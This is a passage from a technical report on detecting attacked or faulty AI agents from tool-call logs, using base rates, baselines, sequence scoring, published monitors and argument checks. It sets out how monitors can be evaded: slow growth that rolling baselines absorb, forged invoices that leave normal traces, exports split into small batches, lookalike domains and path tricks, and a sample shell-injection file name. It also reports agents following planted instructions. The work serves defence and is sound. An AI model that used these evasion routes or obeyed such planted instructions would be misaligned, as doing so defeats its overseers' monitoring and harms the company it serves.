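A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that most alerts are real. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 95 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the normal ones. On average it flags 9.5 malicious sessions and about 1,000 normal ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

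share of alerts that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every malicious session would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

Axelsson introduced this argument to intrusion detection in 1999, borrowing it from the statistics of medical tests. The paper uses the example of a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version published in 2000, adds evidence about the people who respond to alarms.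 There were no experiments with security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false.

The problem also appears in tests of agent detectors. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven published evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. A security team is likely to face a much smaller share. The researchers calculated how their own detectors would perform if 2 per cent of sessions contained an attack. The detector based on tool counts would rank a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88 per cent of the time, but only 7.6 per cent of its alerts would be real, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1 per cent of sessions contained an attack, only 0.4 per cent of its alerts would be real.

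The share of alerts that are real also depends on the kind of harmless work the agent does. At the same 2 per cent attack rate, 11.7 per cent of the detector's alerts would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9 per cent if they all resembled attacks. These percentages come from simple detectors and synthetic data, so they won't hold exactly at a real company, but the company can still use the formula with its own measured false-alarm rate.

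A company can raise the share of alerts that are real by applying the statistical check only where an attack is more likely or would do more harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions involve sending data outside the company, and these include 8 of the 10 malicious ones. The same detector would flag 7.6 malicious sessions and about 20 normal ones, so more than a quarter of its alerts would be real. It would miss the other two malicious sessions, and the company would need fixed rules or exact comparisons to catch those. Ranking the alerts before anyone reads them can also help.

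### Fixed reference periods and rolling windows

A baseline can use a fixed reference period, such as four weeks in March, or a rolling window, such as the latest 28 days. AWS recommends rolling windows, with weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous, because legitimate behaviour changes over time.

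A rolling average can also hide a gradual attack. Suppose an intruder makes the agent open 1 per cent more supplier records each day, starting from 48. Leaving random variation aside, each day's count settles at about 15 per cent above the average of the previous 28 days and stays there for as long as the growth continues. After 180 days the agent opens about 288 records a day, six times the original number. A rule that raises an alert at 50 per cent above the rolling average never detects the increase. The same rule applied to the fixed March average raises an alert on day 41.

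According to Axelsson, a known weakness of anomaly detection is that an attacker may train the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. The company can guard against this by comparing each day's count with both a fixed reference and the rolling window.

| Compared with the rolling window | Compared with the fixed reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sudden change |
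| Normal | High | Slow growth, or an older change that the window has absorbed |
| High | Normal | A return to ordinary work after a quiet period |
| Normal | Normal | No change in this measure |

A small but lasting increase may never cross a daily threshold. If hourly counts vary independently, the daily total has a standard deviation of 12, so a rise from 48 to 60 records a day looks like ordinary variation on any single day. A cumulative sum can reveal the increase. Each day the company subtracts 54 (the fixed average of 48 plus an allowance of 6) from the count and adds the result to the sum, resetting the sum to zero if it turns negative. At 60 records a day, the sum grows by about 6 a day, so an alert level of 60 would reveal the change after roughly ten days.

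Sudden incidents can also distort a rolling window. Suppose an attack causes the agent to open 400 records in one day, and the company leaves that day in its 28-day window. A threshold of three standard deviations above the average then rises from 84 to about 260, so a second, smaller attack might go unnoticed. The company should remove confirmed incidents from the window. It can also end the window a week or two before the present, which gives staff time to find an attack before its data enter the baseline.

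The fixed reference also needs updating, but only after someone has established why behaviour changed. If software automatically replaced the reference whenever it triggered too many alerts, it would become another rolling window. The company should also keep the old references so an investigator can see how much behaviour has changed over several replacements.

### Changes that make the history a poor guide

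Some changes are too abrupt for a rolling window to follow. In December the accounts department may receive twice as many invoices, so the agent will open more supplier records. If the company has last December's records, it can compare the two months. It can also count calls per invoice, which should stay about the same when the workload doubles. It still needs to monitor the total number of calls, because an attacker who floods the agent with false invoices could raise the total without changing the number per invoice.

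*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) reports that rewording a tool's definition or lengthening the list of available tools can change what an agent does. When the definition hashes change, the company should therefore mark the date on the baseline of every agent that receives those definitions. It should also check how those agents use their unchanged tools, since a new search tool may take over work that an agent used to do by reading mail.

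An agent may also behave differently for a short time while it adjusts to new conditions. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a test of 20 models in 18 simulated environments where some details changed without notice. On average, the models needed 10.7 rounds of tool calls per task before a change, 12.7 on the first task it affected, and 11.2 by the fourth. A new baseline that begins on the day of a change could therefore be too high at first.

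### How model and software updates alter tool use

Few direct measurements compare tool use before and after an update. The largest in this report comes from a dissatisfied customer, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, who published an analysis of her team's work with Claude Code in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that the analysis covered over 6,800 sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls. The average number of times the agent read code before editing it fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, which relays an account in The Register.

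The total number of calls might have hidden this change, because fewer reads can coincide with more edits, but the ratio of reads to edits revealed it. But the figures describe one team's unusually complex work, and VibeCodeHQ notes that Laurenzo had Claude Opus 4.6 help measure its own decline by analysing the logs.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the wider complaints to three changes, none of which replaced the model. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and users noticed forgetfulness and odd tool choices. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that limited the text between tool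 calls to 25 words. Broader tests later showed a 3 per cent drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

TechRadar dates the decline Laurenzo described to about February, so Anthropic's changes may not explain all of it. Still, those changes show why the call record needs to include the agent's settings, such as reasoning effort, as well as the agent and model versions. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

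Replacing the model can change how often an agent makes one kind of call without much effect on others. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, all the models ran in the same agent software, and the four that the paper compares in detail made between 13.1 and 13.8 calls per task to their simulated environment. But GPT-5.4 looked up earlier records 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times. A company that switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could see its agent look up old records about 46 times as often, with no attacker involved. These figures come from test tasks, so they don't predict the effect of any particular update in a company.

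Behaviour may also change when the model's name and the agent software stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a test of how one model's judgements influence another showed a clear effect in May 2026 and none in June, with eight runs each time and the same model name and procedure. The paper infers that the supplier updated GPT-4o without announcing it, but this is unconfirmed, and the test did not involve tool use. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The single failure could be due to an unannounced change or to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same version of a model gave inconsistent answers to 2.8 and 7.0 per cent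 of repeated questions.

### Testing an update and building a new baseline

A company can separate the effect of an update from such random variation by running a fixed set of tasks through both versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift as the probability that two successive versions choose different outcomes for the same request. For tool use, the company can compare the list of tools each version calls. Suppose it keeps 200 old invoices in a test system where drafts have no effect. Two runs of the old version use different tools for 9 of them, or 4.5 per cent. The old and new versions differ on 46, or 23 per cent. The update has clearly changed the agent's behaviour, and staff can read those 46 cases to decide whether the change is acceptable.

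The company can repeat the test every day to look for changes the supplier hasn't announced. The test won't detect every difference, because a changed version might call the same tools with worse arguments. *RADE* notes a similar limit and recommends also checking whether the answers are correct.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for its monitor, which compares an agent's reasoning with an approved pattern. When the supplier releases a new model version, the company suspends the agent, discards the old baseline, and builds and validates a new one before the agent returns to work, so that the monitor doesn't use an outdated baseline. But a new baseline needs two to four weeks of live data, which a suspended agent cannot produce. A company whose supplier updates the model every month might also rarely have a complete baseline.

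For the invoice agent, a test on stored invoices followed by a gradual release is more practical. The new version can handle a tenth of the invoices while the old one handles the rest, which gives the company two sets of counts from the same days. The company can then reuse the formula for new agents, treating the old version as the similar agent and giving it a low weight if the test showed large differences. Staff will expect odd behaviour during this period and may dismiss a real attack as an effect of the update. Fixed limits, such as a maximum number of supplier records per day, should therefore stay in force.

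## Detecting unusual choices and sequences of tools

The number of calls can look normal while an agent uses the wrong tools, or the right ones in the wrong order. For example, if the invoice agent drafts a payment without looking up the purchase order, its total for the day falls by only one call.

### Four simple tests

The simplest test raises an alert when an agent calls a tool it has never called before. The company can predict how often ordinary work will trigger this alert with a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. It divides the number of tools the agent has used exactly once by the total number of calls, which gives the approximate chance that the next call goes to a new tool. The invoice agent makes 67,200 calls in four weeks. If it used two tools exactly once each in that time, the chance is about 2 ÷ 67,200 per call, or one alert every two weeks. Fifty agents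 like this would produce three or four alerts a day. The estimate assumes that the agent and its tools stay the same, so a new release may cause a burst of alerts.

A familiar tool can still be wrong for the task. A credit note reduces what the company owes a supplier, so an agent that drafts a payment while handling one has probably made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction. The company can list the tools allowed for each type of task and check every call against the list. The task type should come from software outside the model, such as the program that sorts incoming mail, because a model that mistakes a credit note for an invoice would also report the wrong type.

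Repeated failures often mean the agent is stuck. *TrajAD* (2026), which describes a language model that checks an agent's work step by step, lists invented parameters and endless loops among the common faults. Suppose 2 per cent of calls to the accounting system fail at random. Five failures in a row would almost never happen by chance (0.02⁵ is about 3 in a billion), so they point to an outage or to a problem with this agent. An outage would also affect other agents that use the service. An agent can also get stuck repeating successful calls. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a method that looks for repeating patterns of calls and then checks whether their content also repeats. The second check helps distinguish an agent that is probably stuck reading the same message 40 times from one that may be making progress through 40 different messages.

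The last of these tests compares the mix of tools with the usual mix. Suppose the invoice agent makes its normal 2,400 calls in a day, divided like this:

| Tool | Usual share | Today |
|---|---|---|
| `read_message` | 33.3% | 32% |
| `search_messages` | 16.7% | 30% |
| `get_purchase_order` | 33% | 25% |
| `get_supplier` | 2% | 2% |
| `create_payment_draft` | 15% | 11% |

Half the sum of the differences is about 13 per cent, which is the share of today's calls that would have to go to other tools to restore the usual mix. If calls were independent, chance would produce a difference of about 1.5 per cent. Real days vary more because the calls for one invoice depend on one another. The company should therefore calculate the figure for each past day and set its threshold from those. The agent is searching far more mail than usual. The figure doesn't identify the cause, but suppliers may have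 started to leave order numbers off their invoices.

### Scoring the order of calls

Security researchers were using normal sequences of calls to detect intrusions long before there were AI agents. In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system) that programs such as sendmail made during normal work (*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*). They stored short patterns of these calls and treated a run with many unfamiliar patterns as a possible intrusion. This method suited programs that execute the same code each time. Agents vary more, because a probabilistic model chooses the tools as the task develops. Wang, Pei and colleagues therefore consider existing methods for monitoring software insufficient for agents (*Agent System Operations*, 2026).

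A transition table is a simple way to allow for some variation. It counts how often each tool follows each other tool. These fictional counts come from 1,000 normal invoices:

| Previous step | `read_message` | `search_messages` | `get_purchase_order` | `get_supplier` | `create_payment_draft` | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| `read_message` | 200 | 400 | 1,300 | 20 | 2 | 78 | 2,000 |
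| `search_messages` | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| `get_purchase_order` | 0 | 450 | 570 | 100 | 838 | 22 | 1,980 |
| `get_supplier` | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| `create_payment_draft` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The probability of a step is its count divided by the row's total, and the probability of a trace is the product of its steps' probabilities. In the most common trace, the agent reads the invoice, looks up the purchase order and drafts the payment. This trace's probability is 1 × (1,300 ÷ 2,000) × (838 ÷ 1,980) × 1, or 0.275. If the agent skips the purchase order lookup, the probability is 1 × (2 ÷ 2,000) × 1, or 0.001.

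These products can't be compared directly, because every extra step makes a trace less probable. The trace for a difficult but legitimate invoice may contain eight calls and have a lower probability than the trace that skipped the check. The company can correct for length by dividing the negative base-2 logarithm of each trace's probability by its number of steps. A higher score means a more unusual trace.

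| Trace | Probability | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, order, draft | 0.275 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Read, order, search, read, order, order, supplier, draft | 0.00056 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Read, draft | 0.001 | 3 | 3.3 |

Averaging can hide one strange step in a long trace. In a trace of 50 steps, the jump from reading an invoice to drafting a payment would add only 0.2 to the score, so the company should also record the rarest single step. A step that has never occurred would have a probability of zero, which would make the whole product zero, so it is common to add 0.5 to every count. The unseen step from `search_messages` to `get_supplier` then has a probability of 0.5 ÷ 1,003, or about 1 in 2,000.

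The table covers only pairs of consecutive calls. In the two normal cases where a draft directly followed `read_message`, the agent had looked up the order earlier and then gone back to the invoice. At 400 invoices a day, an alert on this step would cause almost one false alarm a day. Checking longer sequences would avoid these false alarms but require far more data. Ten tools can form 100 pairs but a million sequences of six, and four weeks of work contain only 67,200 calls.

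A fixed rule works better here. It requires the agent to look up a purchase order somewhere in the trace before it drafts a payment. *LeanGuard* (2026) describes software that enforces rules of this kind. In tests, the software stopped 411 calls because they came at the wrong point in a task, mostly before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the relevant resource. However, someone has to write such rules in advance and will not think of every one.

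### How TraceAegis learns normal executions

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, October 2025) describes a detector that learns its rules from past traces. The researchers work at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The detector needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, which a gateway can record, so it can monitor agents whose prompts and reasoning are confidential.

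One of the test agents helps patients find the right hospital department. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find which departments to recommend, and then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopedics and psychiatry. The agent can fetch those two checklists in either order, so a detector that memorised whole sequences would have to learn both orders.

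TraceAegis deals with this by assigning each tool a level. A tool's initial level is the earliest position where it appears in any normal trace. TraceAegis then adjusts the levels until no trace goes from a later level back to an earlier one. In the hospital example, the keyword tool is at level 1, the recommendation tool at level 2 and all the departments at level 3. Tools at the same level are interchangeable. TraceAegis splits each trace into units that contain one tool from each level, so the patient's trace becomes one unit ending in orthopedics and one ending in psychiatry. For 18 departments it has to learn 18 units, whereas there are 306 possible ordered pairs of departments.

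A language model then turns each unit into a rule. For example, if knee pain led to orthopedics in one trace and arm pain did in another, the model merges the two rules into a rule that either symptom can lead to orthopedics.

To check a new trace, TraceAegis splits it in the same way. If any unit is new, TraceAegis flags the trace as a structural anomaly. Otherwise, a language model compares the content of the units with the rules. It would flag a trace in which a patient with foot pain was sent to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the order of the tools was normal.

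The levels suit work that moves in one direction, but the invoice agent often returns to its mail after looking up an order, so the algorithm would have to put the mail and order tools at the same level. It would then split normal traces into units such as "read message, draft payment" and "look up order, draft payment". A trace that skipped the order would contain only the first unit, which TraceAegis has already seen, so its structural check would miss the omission. TraceAegis also only adds to the relationships it has learned, so later normal traces won't remove what it learned from an attack in the training traces.

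### What the TraceAegis tests found

The benchmark uses the hospital agent and an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces from invented requests. Half the abnormal traces had unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half had familiar sequences with wrong content, such as a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, being sent to the equipment division.

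The researchers compared TraceAegis with five language models that judged the traces on their own, and also ran TraceAegis with each of those models. Each cell in the table gives precision and then recall, in per cent. Precision is the share of flagged traces that were abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal traces that the detector flagged.

| Language model | Hospital, model alone | Hospital, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
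|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 59 / 76 | 72 / 93 | 98 / 35 | 77 / 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 / 78 | 93 / 97 | 96 / 49 | 94 / 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79 / 58 | 86 / 94 | 89 / 39 | 99 / 86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88 / 82 | 92 / 97 | 97 / 75 | 88 / 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94 / 78 | 97 / 96 | 95 / 76 | 93 / 93 |

TraceAegis raised recall in all ten comparisons but lowered precision in five. Stronger recent models might do better on their own, so the gap may be smaller today.

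The paper gives no false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated because its accuracy figures imply that the test sets contained equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of normal hospital traces and 7 per cent of normal purchasing traces. Across all the models, the rate ranged from 1 to 36 per cent. Even at 3.3 per cent, a company with 400 invoices a day would get about 13 daily false alarms from this one agent.

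For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model. Its only misses were among the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, where it missed 20 with DeepSeek-V3 and 86 with Gemma. GPT-OSS-120B on its own had missed 137 of these, so the rules helped a lot.

Splitting the traces into units also raised DeepSeek-V3's precision on hospital traces from 65 to 97 per cent, because without the split the model merged visits to several departments into one confused rule.

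The researchers also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on a production agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In an authorised test, staff planted instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 (94 per cent) staged changes to the sequence or content of the agent's steps. The paper doesn't report how often it flagged the agent's ordinary work.

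### Three detectors from 2026

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) uses a small neural network, instead of a large language model, to score the sequence of an agent's steps. Scoring a sequence takes 32 milliseconds, compared with 556 to 734 for the language-model judges the paper cites. On synthetic tests, the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.88 and 0.94. According to Abbasi and colleagues, the test sets from outside sources contained no harmless traces, so they can't show how many false alarms the network would cause on that data.

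Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, also detects attacks without using a large language model as a judge. A small text encoder turns each call's arguments and response into numbers, and a conventional classifier, XGBoost, uses them to label the whole session. Zavrak trained and tested it on RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which attackers had changed the inputs to tools, their outputs or both. On tasks that were not in the training data, it caught 93 per cent of the attacked sessions and flagged 7 per cent of the harmless ones. It did much worse on a second benchmark, ATBench, where it caught 64 per cent and flagged 27 per cent. The classifier works only after a session ends, so it can help with an investigation but can't stop a payment made during the session.

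The RAS-Eval result may be too favourable. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight, and Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's style.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a monitor that does use a language model, to look for hidden malicious commands from models that someone has tampered with. A classifier first picks out calls that look dangerous in themselves, and a language model then judges whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 calls that ran shell commands, the monitor flagged 0.67 per cent of the harmless calls with GPT-5 nano as the judge and 1.73 per cent with Qwen3.5-2B, which was 3.8 times faster. With Qwen it caught every malicious call, but these all contained the same malicious command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect others.

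| Detector | Test data | Harmless cases flagged | When it gives a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two purpose-built agents | 1–36% of traces (calculated) | After the trace; no delay reported |
| *Trajectory Guard* | Synthetic sequences | Only F1 given: 0.88–0.94 | In 32 ms |
| Zavrak | Two research benchmarks | 7% and 27% of sessions | After the session |
| *SilentCall* | 10,007 shell commands | 0.67% and 1.73% of calls | At each call |

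The last rate looks low because it is measured per call. The invoice agent makes six calls per invoice, so a rate of 0.67 per cent per call would mean flagging about 4 per cent of invoices if the errors were independent. That is close to the TraceAegis rate for hospital traces.

Other detectors have had higher false-alarm rates. Zavrak cites one that flagged 66.7 per cent of harmless data, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but raised alerts on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. None of the four detectors in the table has a published false-alarm rate for a company's everyday traffic. To measure its own rate, a company can run a detector for a few weeks without acting on the alerts and have staff read a sample of them.

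### Whether harmful behaviour looks unusual

All these methods assume that the records of harmful behaviour differ from those of normal behaviour. Suppose a criminal sends a forged invoice that quotes a real purchase order. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and drafts the payment, which is the most common trace in the transition table. Hidden instructions can also leave a normal trace if they only change what the agent does with its usual tools. Failures without an attacker can look normal too. Wang and colleagues note that an agent can finish a task with no visible fault in its execution but get the answer wrong because it stopped too early.

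Tests confirm that the choice and order of tools often reveal little about whether a session has been attacked. When Zavrak gave a detector only the tools' names and order, the length of each response and a numerical code for the arguments, it ranked an attacked session above a harmless one 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most attacks in that benchmark changed the content of calls without changing the sequence of tools. A detector that could read the content caught 87 per cent of attacks that changed both the inputs and outputs of tools, but only 37 per cent of those that changed an input alone. The 37 per cent figure is imprecise because the test included only 57 such attacks.

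The metadata result was much higher, at 90 per cent, when sessions from the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which tasks. A company that tests a detector on its own records should therefore keep some types of task out of the training data.

Harmless behaviour can also look strange. Suppose an invoice has no order number, so the agent looks up the supplier using a tax number it found in an old email. This is sensible, but `get_supplier` has never followed `search_messages` in the transition table, so the step would score as rarer than drafting a payment straight after reading an invoice. More capable agents may find more unusual solutions like this. Abbasi and colleagues' tool-count detector flagged 39 per cent of the harmless sessions that resembled attacks, but only 12 per cent of ordinary ones.

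Some models habitually do what a detector treats as suspicious. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory. In harmless sessions, the detector raised an alert exactly when the agent looked something up in its memory before sending an email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash routinely did this, so the false-alarm rate depended on which model the agent used.

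What counts as unusual also varies between datasets. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of computer-generated sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models on simulated tasks. None did better than chance. Detectors of the same types trained on AgentDojo itself ranked attacked sessions above harmless ones between 74 and nearly 100 per cent of the time. The best result probably reflected the wording of the attacks, since five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6 per cent of the successfully attacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A detector may therefore score highly on a benchmark only because it has learned how the attacks in it are worded.

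### Comparing actions with the task

Some researchers compare each action with the user's request instead of with past behaviour. This should allow an agent to pursue the user's goal in a new way, while still catching familiar actions that serve a different goal. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released with its LlamaFirewall software, uses a language model to make this comparison. At each step, the model reads the request and the actions so far, and judges whether the latest action serves a purpose that the user never gave the agent.

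Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck with two language models on the same two benchmarks. AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark, but Meta had evaluated its instructions on AgentDojo, so the AgentDojo result may be too favourable.

| Judge | Benchmark | Attacked sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% |
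| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% |

AlignmentCheck ranked AgentDojo sessions correctly about 93 per cent of the time, whereas the detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance. This supports the case for using task context, but false alarms remain a problem. With Claude, the false alarm rate was almost eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo, so a company can't assume either figure will hold for its own agents. If 2 per cent of sessions contained an attack, about a third of Claude's alerts on AgentDojo would be real, compared with only 5 per cent on AgentDrift.

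AlignmentCheck was fairly good at telling successful attacks from failed ones. In 4,987 AgentDojo sessions, the agent met a malicious instruction but did not carry it out. With Claude, AlignmentCheck flagged 6 per cent of these sessions, and with Llama 21 per cent. A detector that looks for suspicious text would alert staff to many attacks that the agent had already resisted.

The monitor received the names and arguments of the tools but not their results, so it had no access to the instructions hidden in those results. It relied heavily on the tool names. When the researchers masked the names, Llama's ranking accuracy on AgentDrift fell from 86 to 77 per cent. The researchers also left out the agent's explanation of its actions. This explanation could help a judge understand an unfamiliar sequence of tool calls, but it may be misleading if the agent has followed a hidden instruction.

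*Agent-Sentry* (2026) records the user's request, the sequence of calls and the source of each argument, and blocks actions that don't fit known legitimate runs. A language model judges some of the calls. The source of an argument can reveal problems that aren't visible from the tool's name, such as an email recipient that comes from a web page instead of the user.

All these judges need a clear statement of the task. Nobody asks the invoice agent to handle a particular invoice, so its judge would have to use the agent's standing instructions, such as "draft a payment for each invoice that matches a purchase order". The judge could then flag the agent for forwarding old mail, but it would have no reason to flag a payment drafted for the forged invoice that quotes a real order, because the agent would be following its instructions.

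## Detecting unusual parameters in tool calls

An agent can call its usual tools in the usual order and still do harm through the values it supplies. It might draft a payment to an unfamiliar bank account for a forged invoice, or request a thousand times as many rows as usual in a routine database export. A company can check such values first against the tool's schema, then against fixed rules, and finally against past calls.

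### Checking arguments against the schema

Suppose the company also runs a reporting agent that answers staff questions from the accounting database. Its export tool has this approved input schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "table": { "type": "string", "enum": ["orders", "suppliers"] },
    "limit": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
  },
  "required": ["table", "limit"],
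  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The gateway rejects a call that leaves out the row limit, sets it to "fifty", names another table or adds a field. It should check calls against the approved copy of the schema, because otherwise a server could add a field to the schema and calls using that field would pass. Some schema settings also check less than they appear to. Many validators, for example, ignore `"format": "email"` unless someone turns that check on.

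The agent normally asks for 50 rows, but one day it asks for 50,000 rows of the `suppliers` table, which may be every supplier the company has ever used. The call passes validation because the table is on the list and 50,000 is a positive whole number. Validating text has the same problem. Errico and colleagues note that input validation prevents some injection attacks but can't stop a model from following malicious instructions in syntactically valid input.

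The NSA recommends validating each call against the schema, and also against expected ranges and the context where the data will be used. In its example, an attacker targets an agent that interprets mathematics, manipulating a parameter called `context` so that the tool reads or writes files while the mathematical input and output look valid.

### Fixed rules for ranges, destinations, paths and fields

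A fixed rule can express limits that the tool's developer left out of the schema or couldn't know. Simple versions of these rules are often easy to get around:

| Rule | Example | How a simple version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An export may contain at most 100,000 rows | The agent splits a large export into many small ones |
| Destination | Mail may go only to suppliers' domains | A search for `northpack.example` also accepts `northpack.example.attacker.example` |
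| Path | Files must be in `/exports/finance/` | `/exports/finance/../hr/pay.csv` starts correctly but leads to another folder |
| Forbidden field | The agent may not set `bcc` | Another mail server calls the field `blind_copy` |

The gateway should therefore resolve a path and extract the exact domain from an address before it applies the rule.

The NSA describes a case of tool parameter injection in which attackers sent malformed MCP messages to open-source agents, and simple tools executed the parameters without sanitising them. This exposed sensitive server data. Because the agents lacked contextual validation and logging, the attackers could run arbitrary commands through legitimate interfaces. The NSA doesn't give the parameters, but a similar attack could work on a hypothetical file-compression tool that inserts a file name into a shell command. The name `report.csv; cat /etc/passwd`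 would make the tool run a second command that prints a system file. A gateway rule that allows only letters, digits, dots and hyphens would reject this name. The server should also pass the file name as data, so that the shell never interprets it as a command.

Writing rules for hundreds of tools is laborious because servers use different names for the same thing. *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) gives the example of `limit`, `maxResults` and `count`, which can all set the number of results. Its system uses a language model to read each tool definition in advance and translate such names into a common vocabulary, so that one rule can cover many tools. The researchers based the vocabulary on 56 widely used MCP servers. Calls to tools the system hasn't yet analysed bypass the check, so a company should block them or review them separately.

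AEGIS sets its limits through load tests. It raises a parameter until the server produces too many errors, then uses the highest value at which the server remained stable. This protects the server, but a database may return 50,000 rows without being overloaded, so the company needs a separate limit on how much data the agent should take. If the year-end accounts need an export of 80,000 rows, that limit has to be at least 80,000, which is too high to stop an unusual request for 50,000.

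### Scoring numbers against past calls

To compare the request with past calls, the company can calculate a robust score on a logarithmic scale:

score = 0.6745 × (log₁₀ *x* − *m*) ÷ MAD

Here *x* is the new value and *m* is the median of the past values' logarithms. The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures the spread of those logarithms and is the median of their distances from *m*.

The agent's past row limits have a median of 50, so *m* is about 1.7. The MAD of their logarithms is 0.2, so half the limits were between about 32 and 79. The logarithm of 50,000 is about 4.7, so the score is 0.6745 × 3 ÷ 0.2, or about 10.

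The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios, so an increase from 50 to 500 counts as much as one from 500 to 5,000. The median limits the influence of past extremes. For example, one export of 50,000 rows among a thousand exports of 50 would double the average but leave the median unchanged. The factor 0.6745 converts the MAD to the scale of standard deviations, because half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre.

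| Rows requested | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 |
| 50,000 | 10.1 |

A common cut-off of 3.5 would flag requests for more than about 545 rows. Real row limits rarely follow a normal distribution and often cluster on round numbers, so the score can't be read as a probability. The company should test the cut-off on past calls to see how many false alarms it would cause.

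The formula fails if more than half the past values are identical, because the MAD is then zero. The company can set a minimum MAD, such as 0.05, or treat any new value as a first occurrence. Some tools use 0 or −1 to mean "no limit", or return everything if the agent omits the field. These cases need their own rule, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm and a missing field has no value to score. An attacker can also avoid a high score by making a thousand exports of 50 rows. The company can catch this by applying the same formula to the total number of rows exported per day.

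The score also depends on which invoices are grouped together. Suppose one supplier's invoices have a median of €4,000 and a MAD of 0.1. A payment draft for €42,500 would score 6.9. If the company instead pooled the invoices from all its suppliers, and these had a median of €2,000 and a MAD of 0.5, the same draft would score only 1.8.

### Recipients, identifiers, text and code

Values that aren't quantities need other comparisons:

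| Value | Comparison | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient domain | Has this agent written to the domain before? | An attacker's account at a mail provider that suppliers also use |
| Lasting identifier, such as a mailbox | Has this agent used it before? | Misuse of a familiar mailbox |
| Changing identifier, such as an order number | Does the order belong to the supplier in the same call? | A forged invoice that quotes a real order |
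| Free text | Length, account numbers, similarity to past messages | A harmful request in ordinary wording |
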